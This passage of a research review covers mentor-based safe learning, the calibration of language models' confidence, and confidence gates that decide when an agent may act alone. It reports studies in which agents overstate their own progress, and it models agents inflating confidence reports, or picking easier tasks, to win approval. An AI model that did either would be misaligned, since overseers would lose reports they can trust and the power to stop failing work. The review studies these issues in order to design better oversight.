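The central assumption, called local generalization, is that the mentor's advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, using the advice from situation *x*′ in situation *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. *L* is another slope limit, but the agent doesn't need to know its value.

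The algorithm is fairly simple. At each step:

1. A standard learning method, trained on the mentor's past answers, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
3. If there is one, the agent takes the action. Occasionally, at random, it asks anyway so that it keeps learning.
4. If there isn't, the agent asks and does what the mentor does.

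The proof works because the learning method limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the similarity test limits how risky each departure can be. Chernova and Veloso's simulated car also checked its distance from past demonstrations, but without such a proof.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for how many questions an agent asks and how much extra risk of catastrophe it takes on. If a single number describes each situation and all the constants in the formulas are 1, then over 10,000 steps the agent asks about 1,000 questions and makes about 10 mistakes. Each mistake has at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, so the total extra risk is about 10%. Over 100 million steps, the agent uses a much stricter test of similarity. It asks about a million questions and makes about 100 mistakes,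 but each carries a risk of at most 0.01%, so the total extra risk is about 1%.

Over the longer period, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls from 10% to 1%. Plaut and colleagues call this self-sufficiency: the number of questions grows more slowly than time, so the fraction of the agent's decisions that involve the mentor approaches zero. The total number of questions keeps rising, however, so the mentor must always remain available.

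The 2024 paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn reward, in a world where each action affects which situations come next. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but acts independently, so an agent that gets stuck in a bad situation gets no credit for acting well from there. The agent's shortfall in reward also grows more slowly than time, so its average reward approaches the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such proof for an agent with infinitely many possible situations and no resets.

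These rates get much worse as situations become more complex. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, halving the share of steps on which the learner asks a question takes 2^(2*n* + 2) times as many steps. That is 16 times as many for one number and about 4 million times as many for ten. The camera image on Kahn and colleagues' drone had 256 pixels, so *n* would be 256 if each pixel counted as one number.

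### When even a mentor isn't enough

Plaut and colleagues also proved that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and makes the right action in each independent of the others, so a question about one section gives no information about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. The agent can only guess in the at least 9,000 sections it never asks about, so it is wrong on roughly 450,000 steps. If *L* is 1, local generalization keeps the average risk of each wrong action to 0.0025%, but over 450,000 such actions the chance of survival falls to about 0.001%.

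Ruling this out requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn, such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance." A mentor who brakes at 5 metres would also brake at 4, so the agent can learn about many cases from one answer. For families like this one, the proof also requires some randomness in the situations, so that an adversary can't select the exact ones that would make the agent err.

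### Pessimistic and delegative learners

Plaut and colleagues measure similarity between situations, whereas two earlier proposals have the agent reason about which world it might be in. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that assigns probabilities to many models of the world. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95%, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It tends to defer to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and always defers when every option has a worst case of zero. For any type of event that has never happened, Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The proof imagines a copy of the true world in which all reward stops once the event occurs.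 Until then, observations can't distinguish the copy from the true world, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps the copy among its selected models and expects to gain nothing by causing the event. Designers don't have to define the disaster in advance, but the agent must be extremely pessimistic. If it initially gives the copy a probability of 0.01%, a 99% guarantee requires a threshold of 99.9999%. Such an agent would also avoid causing beneficial events for the first time, and in general nobody could compute its decisions.

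Kosoy's delegative learner can pass any decision to an advisor and observe what the advisor does. It keeps a list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor, and drops those that become improbable. It takes an action itself only if, under every remaining hypothesis, the advisor would sometimes take that action in the same state. In the two-action example, it delegates, sees the advisor choose *a*, and can infer that *a* is safe. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose the best action with some minimum probability, which could be as low as 5%. The learner can then come close to the best possible performance even if the advisor wastes most of their time, whereas the proofs of Plaut and colleagues and of Cohen and Hutter guarantee only that the learner matches its mentor. Planning 10,000 times further ahead takes only about ten times as many delegations. These results require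 a finite number of states and hypotheses, with the true hypothesis among them. Plaut and colleagues object that a real agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

A safe starting point is the easiest to check because engineers can keep running the current controller and count its failures. However, a controller that is safe with a new battery may not be safe with an old one.

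Measurements can only disprove a slope limit. If comfort drops by 3 points over 1 mA, a limit of 2 points per mA is too low. But no number of gentle slopes measured elsewhere can rule out a sudden drop between two tested settings. Physical knowledge helps with machines, since a motor can deliver only so much force. It helps less with software, where deleting the decimal point from a payment of $100.00 turns it into $10,000. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 mm. They answer that a good description of the situation would not treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar. Whoever chooses the description then has to anticipate such jumps.

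The mentor approach also needs a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm requires perfect measurements of distance, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem. An agent relying on the Italian air-quality sensor would not have asked for help, because the sensor's misleading winter readings looked familiar.

A mentor's accident record is some evidence of safety, but it covers only what the mentor chose to do. Cohen and Hutter warn that someone who would never take a dangerous sequence of actions by accident may still fail to recognise one when an agent begins it. This is a reason to have mentors demonstrate what they would do, as in all three proposals, rather than approve the agent's plans. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to automate a task if no mentor can do it safely almost all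 the time.

Nobody can confirm that a list of hypotheses contains the truth. Cohen and Hutter can make the list so broad that this assumption is harmless, but then the agent's calculations become impossible in practice. A doubtful slope limit is easier to deal with because engineers can double it, and SafeOpt or LoSBO will then take steps half as long. Engineers have no similar safety margin to add if the list omits the true world.

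## Does a language model know when it is likely to be wrong?

Learning from a mentor works only if the agent can tell when it needs to ask. A robot has to infer this from disagreement among its networks or from unfamiliar inputs, but anyone can ask a language model how sure it is. The stated confidence of the better recent models separates their right answers from their wrong ones fairly well on single questions, but agents built on such models tend to overestimate how much they have achieved on long tasks, often by a wide margin.

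### Five signals

Developers can gate a model's answers on any of five main signals.

- Stated confidence is a number, usually from 0 to 100, that the prompt asks the model to give with its answer. This works with any model and costs almost nothing. But the model generates the number in the same way as the rest of its text, so it need not match how often such answers are right.
- Token probabilities come from the writing process itself. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each one, and the average of their logarithms gives a score for the answer. The score reflects how predictable the wording was, so a correct answer can score low just because there were several good ways to phrase it.
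- Agreement between repeated answers requires asking the same question several times. If eight answers out of ten are "Lisbon", the confidence in Lisbon is 80%. Ten answers cost about ten times as much as one, and the method misses any mistake that the model makes every time.
- A second model's judgement comes from a separate request to rate the answer. The judge may have the same blind spots as the model it is judging, especially if it is another copy of that model.
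- A small classifier can read the model's internal state, the long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The classifier learns from graded answers which patterns tend to accompany errors. It needs access to those numbers, which companies that sell their models as an online service don't normally provide.

### What a gate needs

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared all of these except repeated answers, which they left out because of the computation required. They tested Gemma 2, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, on 10,705 questions, and it answered 81% correctly. Their internal classifier takes 2,304 numbers from the model's last layer after the final token of the answer. It computes a weighted sum of these numbers, adds a constant, and turns the result into a probability with the logistic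 function. It learned its weights from about 75,000 graded answers.

They also trained classifiers that read only the text of the question and answer, for use with closed models. In the table, the calibration error is the average gap between the score and the share of answers that were right. AUROC and resolution both measure discrimination. AUROC is the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing gets 0.5. Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy of each group of similarly scored answers and the overall accuracy. Here it could be at most about 0.15.

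| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | AUROC | Answers automated at 95% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal classifier | 0.22 | 0.064 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 22.7% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.051 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Separate judgement by the same model | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0.57 | 0% |

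The model's stated confidence had a third of the internal classifier's calibration error, but it was useless as a gate because no threshold on it picked out a set of answers that were 95% correct. It took only eight different values across all the questions, and most of them were close to the model's overall accuracy. Confidence values like these can produce a low calibration error without showing which answers to check.

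Engineers can mostly repair the classifier by correcting its scale, but no relabelling can repair stated confidence, which barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, much like the crash signal that always read 5%. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, a signal might read 70% on 50 answers, all of them right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 30 are right. Its calibration error is 0.30 and its resolution is 0.04. Anyone with a record of graded answers can relabel 70% as 100% and 30% as 60%, which removes the calibration error and leaves a set of 50 correct answers to automate.

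Alves and Vermeersch made this repair with Platt scaling, a standard method that stretches and shifts the scale using two fitted numbers. It cut the internal classifier's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 and left the order of the answers, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. After Platt scaling, every signal had a calibration error of 0.02 or less, so the signals differed almost entirely in discrimination.

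With the gate set for 95% accuracy, the internal classifier let 62% of answers through without review. Of the answers left for people to check, 43% were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. Reviewers would therefore find more errors than if they checked the same number of answers at random.

These figures come from one very small model, and 98.5% of the test questions came from SQuAD, a dataset where the answer is always in a given passage. The other 164 questions, about common misconceptions, were too few to show whether the internal classifier or the separate judgement did better. On six new question-answering datasets, the classifier still ranked answers best, with an average AUROC of 0.82. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the answers it let through fell from 95% to 88%, so an operator who used the classifier on a new kind of document without checking it would more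 than double its error rate. Even when the researchers chose a new threshold using the new answers, it could let through only 21% of them at 95% accuracy.

### Single questions and recent models

Larger models rate their own answers much better than Gemma 2 did. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 for the stated confidence of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.85 for that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Measuring confidence by the agreement between ten answers gave lower AUROCs, 0.73 and 0.75, even though it takes more computation. On two other sets of tasks, however, the AUROC of stated confidence was only 0.62 to 0.75 across four models.

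ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions that they had kept private. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and honestly stating 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

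The Brier score depends on accuracy, calibration and discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right and scored 0.103. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 82.7% confidence would score 0.143, which is worse, so Gemini's stated confidence must have distinguished to some extent between its right and wrong answers. Part of this may have been easy, because a quarter of the questions were practically unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

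Two models can be about equally accurate and still differ greatly in how well a gate works on them. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models from six companies answered each of 41 finance and insurance questions three times by searching a folder of documents. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for all 123 of its answers. A gate set at 90% would have let them all through, although 17% were wrong. The same gate would have let through 97 (79%) of the answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, of which about 5% were wrong. It would have held back the rest, including 20 answers with a stated confidence in the 80s, of which only 65% were right.

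When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, 11% of the answers Fable 5 gave with over 90% confidence were wrong. The number of wrong answers rose only from five to nine, so the increase could be partly chance. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so all these error rates may be too high.

A language model's confidence can also be high mainly in cases where it changes nothing. Argonne National Laboratory runs an assistant for users of its supercomputers, and a set of fixed rules diagnoses why the assistant's answers fail. In *AskALCF*, Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026) let a language model overrule those diagnoses. The results matched expert opinion in 77% of 99 cases when they accepted the model's view only if its stated confidence was at least 0.8, and in 80% when they always accepted it. The model's confidence was often highest when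 it agreed with the rules. They eventually let it overrule only the rules that relied on weak evidence, which raised the figure to 81%. These differences amount to a few cases, but the confidence threshold brought no benefit over always accepting the model's view.

### From one answer to a hundred steps

Ordinary errors compound just as the risk of catastrophe does. If errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the agent could make no more than about one error in 950 steps. If it instead noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 would be left with an error, and it would finish about 90% of the time.

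A gate that checks each step separately can miss the risk that accumulates over a long task. Suppose the gate stops the agent whenever its confidence falls below 95%. An agent that is 99% confident at every step, and correct 99% of the time, would never trigger the gate, yet it would fail about 63 out of 100 tasks that each take 100 steps.

Multiplying step confidences together to forecast success on a whole task magnifies small calibration errors. If an agent's confidence in each of 100 steps is 99% but the true rate is 98%, the forecast is 37% and the actual success rate is 13%. Steps also differ in difficulty. In Sánchez's tests with irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 67% of questions correctly when they were designed to need five linked look-ups. If every look-up were equally reliable, each would succeed 92% of the time, and the model would get about 85% of two-look-up questions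 right, but it got all 24 right. Many tasks also allow several routes, so it may be impossible to label a single step right or wrong. An agent therefore needs to forecast directly whether the whole attempt will succeed.

### Training an agent to forecast failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model to make such forecasts. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and it had to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. At every step it chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The training worked as follows:

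1. The agent attempts the same task six times.
2. Each attempt ends in success (*Y* = 1) or failure (*Y* = 0), and every step in the attempt gets that label.
3. A step with stated confidence *c* earns a reward of 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², on top of the reward for succeeding.
4. Training makes actions and confidence statements more likely if they earned more than the average for that task.

The squared term makes honesty the best policy. If attempts at a task succeed 20% of the time, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.35. (This holds only if nothing else depends on the number, and a gate that gives more freedom for higher confidence would change the incentive.)

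Hathidara tried four versions of this reward. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails, which lowered its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Its ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones improved less. In the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49%. The agent's success rate stayed at about 20%.

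The AUROC of an agent's confidence can be misleading because failed attempts tend to run longer. When Hathidara counted all steps, a rule that simply lowered its score by one at every step did at least as well as the trained agents' confidence. That rule was no better than guessing in the first three steps, so the agents' AUROC over those steps is the evidence of real foresight.

Hathidara then distinguished between predicting which tasks the agent will fail and predicting which attempts at the same task will fail. Almost all the improvement was in the first. Before training, the agent gave a forecast of exactly 50% at the first step of every task in a sample of 64, and afterwards it could partly rank tasks from the start. Its predictions about attempts at the same task didn't clearly improve in ALFWorld, and in a second environment, TextWorld, they improved only in the early steps. Keller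 and colleagues found the same pattern in their robot, whose uncertainty estimates mostly distinguished tasks it had practised from tasks it hadn't. A supervisor could use such forecasts to help decide which tasks to give an agent, but couldn't rely on them to notice that an attempt has started to go wrong. Larger models may learn more from this training than a 7-billion-parameter model did.

### Overconfidence about finished work

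Judging finished work should be easier than predicting beforehand whether it will succeed, because the model can inspect the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. For each task, one copy of a model wrote the code, and another copy, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance that it worked.

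| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked tasks slightly better before any code was written than after reading the code. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. Estimates made during the work were little better. They fell as the work went on in 97% of Claude's attempts and 71% of GPT's, and they fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones.

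Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of checking whether the code was correct made the estimates more realistic. GPT's estimates fell by 11 percentage points on working code and 12 on broken code, so they separated the two barely better than before. Platt scaling corrected the overall level of the estimates far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on working code and 16 on broken code, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64. This suggests that the prompt helped Claude tell working code from broken code, though the sample is too small to be sure.

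Those models are about a year old, but overconfidence persists in newer ones. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chance of success before starting command-line tasks. The gap was 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the least overconfident, and 38 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of tasks, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents overestimated their own scores on long, specialised tasks, and that more reasoning effort made almost no difference. On the single questions used by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, however, GPT-5 had a better Brier score at its standard effort setting than at its low one. In a sign of progress, Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim that it has completed a task.

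The newest models with detailed measurements are in *EmbodiedMonitor*, a study of simulated household robots by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They gave 100 tasks to eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and sometimes interfered, for example by making the robot drop what it was holding. Although the models could usually see the result in the next camera image, late in the tasks they overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 percentage points. One robot that was supposed to eat bread ate an aubergine and reported progress with 96% confidence. After falsely reporting progress on a step, the models also became more confident that the whole task would succeed.

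After a task ended, the models' confidence in their own account of what they had done had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.86, well above the 0.51 to 0.58 for finished code. Newer models may be better at this, but the household tasks also ranged from waving to long sequences of chores, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes ranking easier. Checking whether a lamp is on is also simpler than checking whether code handles every case.

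Recalibration reduced the calibration error for all eight models and every type of report. For Gemini 3.8 Flash's reports on whether its latest action had achieved anything, the error fell to 0.03 percentage points, which is nearly perfect by that measure. The scores would still be almost useless to a gate, because the recalibrated scores were all close to the model's average accuracy and the original scores had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance.

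## Will a system report its confidence honestly if confidence buys freedom?

The models in those tests gained nothing by stating a higher number, but an agent behind a gate does, because it is allowed to act if its number is high enough. If training rewards it for acting as well as for accuracy, the report that maximizes its reward is often higher than its true chance of success.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

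A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probability, and only that, gives the best average score. Some reasonable-looking rules are not strictly proper. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success, and its penalty is the distance between its report and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Its average penalty is 0.48 if it reports 60% but only 0.40 if it reports 100%, so it does better by exaggerating.

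The Brier score squares the distance. Stating 60% now costs 0.24, while stating 100% still costs 0.40. For any report *r* and true chance *p*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The report has no effect on *p*(1 − *p*), and (*r* − *p*)² is zero only when *r* = *p*.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes language models trained with a reward for right answers combined with a Brier penalty. If the two terms have equal weight, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. The answer most likely to be right therefore earns the most, even though a model could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence.

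### Adding a reward for approval

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, studied what happens when approval has a reward of its own. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and approval is worth 0.2. Leaving out the part that the report can't change, the agent's average payoff is

*V* = −(*r* − *p*)² + 0.2 × *q*(*r*)

where *q*(*r*) is the chance that a report of *r* gets approval.

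Suppose approval rises in proportion to the reported confidence *r*, so that *q*(*r*) = *r*. Raising *r* slightly then increases the reward from approval at a rate of 0.2 and lowers the reward for accuracy at a rate of 2(*r* − *p*), where *p* is the system's actual confidence. These rates are equal when *r* − *p* = 0.1, so the system does best by reporting 0.10 above its actual confidence, up to the maximum of 1.

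Now suppose approval requires a report of at least 0.8. An agent whose chance of success, *p*, is lower than that can report honestly and get no approval, or it can report exactly 0.8, losing (0.8 − *p*)² in accuracy but gaining a reward of 0.2. The agent gains overall by inflating its report if *p* is above 0.8 − √0.2, or about 0.35.

| True chance of success | Best report if only accuracy counts | Best report if approval is proportional | Best report if approval requires 80% |
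| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

An operator who knows the weights can correct most reports under the proportional gate by subtracting 0.10. No correction works under the threshold, because the system reports the same confidence for a task with a 36% chance of success as for one with a 79% chance.

Suppose an agent's tasks have true chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the agent reports honestly, the 80% threshold lets through 20 tasks in 100, and two of them fail. If it instead reports whatever earns the most reward, the threshold lets through about 65, and 21 fail. The proportional gate is no safer because it lets through about 22 failures, many of them on tasks the agent itself reported as unlikely to succeed.

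Training makes behaviour that earns more reward more likely, so it can push a system's reported confidence upwards even if the system never reasons about the benefits of lying.

### The three-way conflict

Lovén and colleagues prove that an agent can't fully achieve helpfulness, calibration and autonomy together. Helpfulness here means always choosing the most useful action, calibration means reporting its true chance of success, and autonomy means always getting approval. The proof needs two assumptions:

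1. Some tasks exceed the agent's competence, so the most useful action has a true chance of success below the approval threshold.
2. The approval rule is meaningful, so a report below the threshold is more likely to bring a refusal than approval.

If an agent's confidence in the most useful action is below the threshold for acting alone, it can't count on approval when it reports honestly. It has to give up approval, honesty or usefulness, and it matters which one. Suppose a coding agent needs 80% confidence to act alone and has a 60% chance of correctly rewriting a payment system. It can report 60% and wait for a person, report 80% and go ahead, or fix a spelling mistake in the documentation instead and honestly report 99%. A reward for approval makes waiting less attractive.

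The proof uses a stricter definition of calibration than usual: each report has to match the true chance of success on that particular task. Under the usual definition, the conflict can disappear. An agent that succeeds at 85% of its tasks could report 85% every time. It would be calibrated, always clear the 80% threshold and always be free to choose the most useful action. Its reports would not distinguish tasks it is likely to complete from tasks it is likely to fail, but it would still pass an audit that checked only calibration.

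### Raising the threshold

An operator who knows how much a system will inflate its reports can cancel the effect by raising the approval threshold. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) gives the example of an operator who wants to approve every task with at least a 40% chance of success, when approval is worth 0.09 to the system. For a task at exactly 40%, it is worth inflating the report by up to √0.09, or 30 percentage points. A threshold of 70% therefore lets through all the tasks above 40% and none below. Reports for tasks between 40% and 70% are still inflated, which matters to anyone who uses them for another purpose.

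This fix fails in the earlier example because letting through only tasks with a true chance of at least 80% would require a threshold of 0.8 + √0.2, or about 125%. With the Brier score, a suitable threshold exists only if the value of approval, relative to accuracy, is at most (1 − *s*)², where *s* is the operator's standard. That limit is 0.04 for a standard of 80% and 0.0001 for a standard of 99%, so the fix is available in fewer cases when the operator is more cautious.

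The developer could also give accuracy more weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 20 would reduce the relative value of approval to 0.01, and a threshold of 90% would then enforce the 80% standard. Another option is the logarithmic score, which has an infinite penalty for stating 100% and being wrong. With that score and the original weights, a threshold of about 96.5% would work. To set any of these thresholds, the operator must know what approval is worth to the agent. Lovén and colleagues also point out that there may be no single threshold that works for all tasks if some bring a larger reward than others.

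### The experiment with 540 configurations

Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions by selecting among a model's answers, without training the model. They used Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that Hathidara trained, on 100 tasks: 40 in arithmetic, 30 factual questions and 30 programming exercises. The procedure was as follows:

1. The model answers each task 32 times in each of five batches, which gives 16,000 answers.
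2. Each answer gets a confidence score based on its token probabilities. (Stated confidence was useless. In an earlier run, 93% of the selected answers stated 100% and the rest stated 95%.)
3. Each answer also gets a payoff, which is the reward for clearing the threshold minus the Brier penalty, calculated from whether the answer was right.
4. The answer with the highest payoff wins.

The 540 configurations combined six pool sizes from 1 to 32 answers, six weights on approval from 0 to 4, three thresholds and the five batches.

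With no reward for approval, choosing the best of 32 answers improved the average Brier score from 0.55 to 0.27. With the largest reward, the score was 41% worse than with none. The effect was clearest on the 72 tasks that the model got right less than 70% of the time. With a threshold of 0.7 and a reward for approval, 66% of the winning answers to these tasks had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of answers chosen at random and 19% of the first answers in each pool. Confidence inflation rose with the reward and levelled off once approval counted as much as accuracy, which makes sense if a report only has to reach the threshold.

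The researchers repeated the experiment with two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. All five statistical tests came out the same way as before, although the researchers had revised two of them after first specifying them. One test found more inflation on hard tasks than on easy ones, but it adds little support for the theory because answers chosen at random showed the same pattern, which reflects overconfidence the model already had.

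Selecting answers is a partial stand-in for training. The selection rule included the reward for approval, so it necessarily favoured answers above the threshold wherever the pool had any. The experiment shows that a model's answers vary enough for such a rule to have a large effect, but it doesn't show a model learning to inflate its confidence. The confidence signal was also poor to begin with. Even the improved Brier score of 0.27 is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50%.

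Training could also fail to find the reward. Under an 80% threshold, an agent with a 50% chance of success loses accuracy by reporting 55% and gains nothing. It benefits only if its reports vary enough to sometimes reach 80%. Lovén and colleagues prove that if an honest agent's reports follow a bell curve around the true chance, the average training step under the Brier score raises them. Under some lopsided distributions, the step can lower them instead. They leave experiments with actual training to future work.

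### Forecasts that decide what happens

The derivation assumes that every task gets a score, including those the gate blocks. In practice, if a person refuses to let an agent try something, nobody may find out whether it would have succeeded.

The incentive to inflate then depends on how the score treats blocked tasks. Suppose they score zero and the other numbers stay the same. If the Brier score is a pure penalty, the agent risks that penalty only by acting, so it gains from inflating a report only when the task's true chance of success is above about 73%. If the agent instead receives 1 minus the penalty, as in Hathidara's training, it loses that reward whenever a task is blocked, so it gains by reporting at least 80% on every task, even a hopeless one.

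A related problem arises when forecasts drive decisions. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that if a decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule can give a forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about every action. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever seems likelier to make a profit. The current forecast is a 2/3 chance for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert, whose pay depends on how much she improves the forecast for the chosen option, agrees about wind but gives solar only a 1/3 chance. If she says so, the company picks wind and she earns nothing. If she also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company picks solar and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting that forecast.

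This expert lies because only the chosen option gets a score, not because she cares which kind of power the company chooses. In Lovén and colleagues' model, every task gets a score, and the incentive to lie comes from the value of approval. A real agent could have both incentives.

Chen and colleagues showed how to fix the first of them. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being chosen and divides each score by that chance. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for proportionally more, students have no reason to neglect any. For an AI agent, the operator could let a random 5% of below-threshold tasks go ahead and multiply their scores by 20. The average score would then be the same as if every task had been scored.

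This method requires the operator to allow some attempts that will probably fail, which is acceptable only if those failures are recoverable. It also barely reduces the incentive to inflate confidence. Clearing the threshold raises the chance of approval from 5% to 100%, which is worth 0.19 instead of 0.2, so the system would start inflating its confidence at a true chance of success of about 36% instead of 35%.

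Later work tries to avoid the random choices. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something that can be observed whichever action the decision maker takes. For a coding agent, that might be whether its program passes tests in an isolated copy of the system. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has several forecasters compete so that one gains what another loses, which reduces the need to randomise.

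### Removing the incentive

Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate critic, trained only for accuracy, report the system's confidence. Approval doesn't increase the critic's reward, so it scores best by reporting the true probability. The internal classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained on graded answers would qualify as such a critic.

The proof assumes that the critic has as much information about the chance of success as the acting component does. Modest errors in the critic's reports affect the gate more than the Brier score. If the reports are always 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability, the critic's average Brier penalty rises by only 0.01. But if tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and the threshold is 80%, the gate wrongly lets through one task in 20.

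The proof also assumes that the acting component always chooses the most useful action. If its training still rewards it for getting approval, it may learn to produce work that the critic overrates. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had trouble telling working code from broken code even when the code's author had no incentive to make them overrate it.

A second proposal is for the operator to commit in advance to a rule for which tasks the agent may do alone. The agent hands over the rest. In the version that Lovén and colleagues analyse, a verifier also blocks any departure from the rule, including a dishonest report. This is a strong assumption, because an operator who could detect every dishonest report would have largely solved the problem already. A simpler version makes permission depend only on things the agent's report can't affect, such as the type of task. Honest reporting is then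 the agent's best strategy again, but the operator can no longer use the reports to tell routine cases from difficult ones when granting permission.

The developer could also reward the agent when it is refused approval. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) introduced scoring rules for experts who have a stake in the decision. The rules compensate the experts when the decision goes against them. In the running example, the agent would receive 0.2 for every blocked task, so approval would bring no advantage. This is easy if approval is an explicit term in the training reward, but harder if the advantage of approval is a side effect of something else.

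### Does this happen in practice?

The model covers single decisions, but a real agent makes many and builds up an operating record. In the example with evenly spread tasks, those reported at exactly 80% would succeed only 58% of the time. By the formula that Lovén and colleagues use, about 120 outcomes would be enough to detect this with at most a 5% chance of error either way, while a gap of 5 percentage points would take about 2,400. If the operator responds by tightening the gate, an agent whose training also rewards later approvals has a reason to be honest now. The model omits this incentive and assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success, which agents on long tasks often don't.

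The biggest assumption is that training rewards autonomy. Lovén and colleagues based their case on the general form of published training methods and did not examine how any company trains a deployed system. They note that common methods avoid the conflict only because those methods don't reward accurate confidence. A developer could still reward autonomy by accident, for example by rewarding only finished tasks and giving no reward for an attempt once the agent stops to ask for help. Acting alone would then bring more reward than asking.

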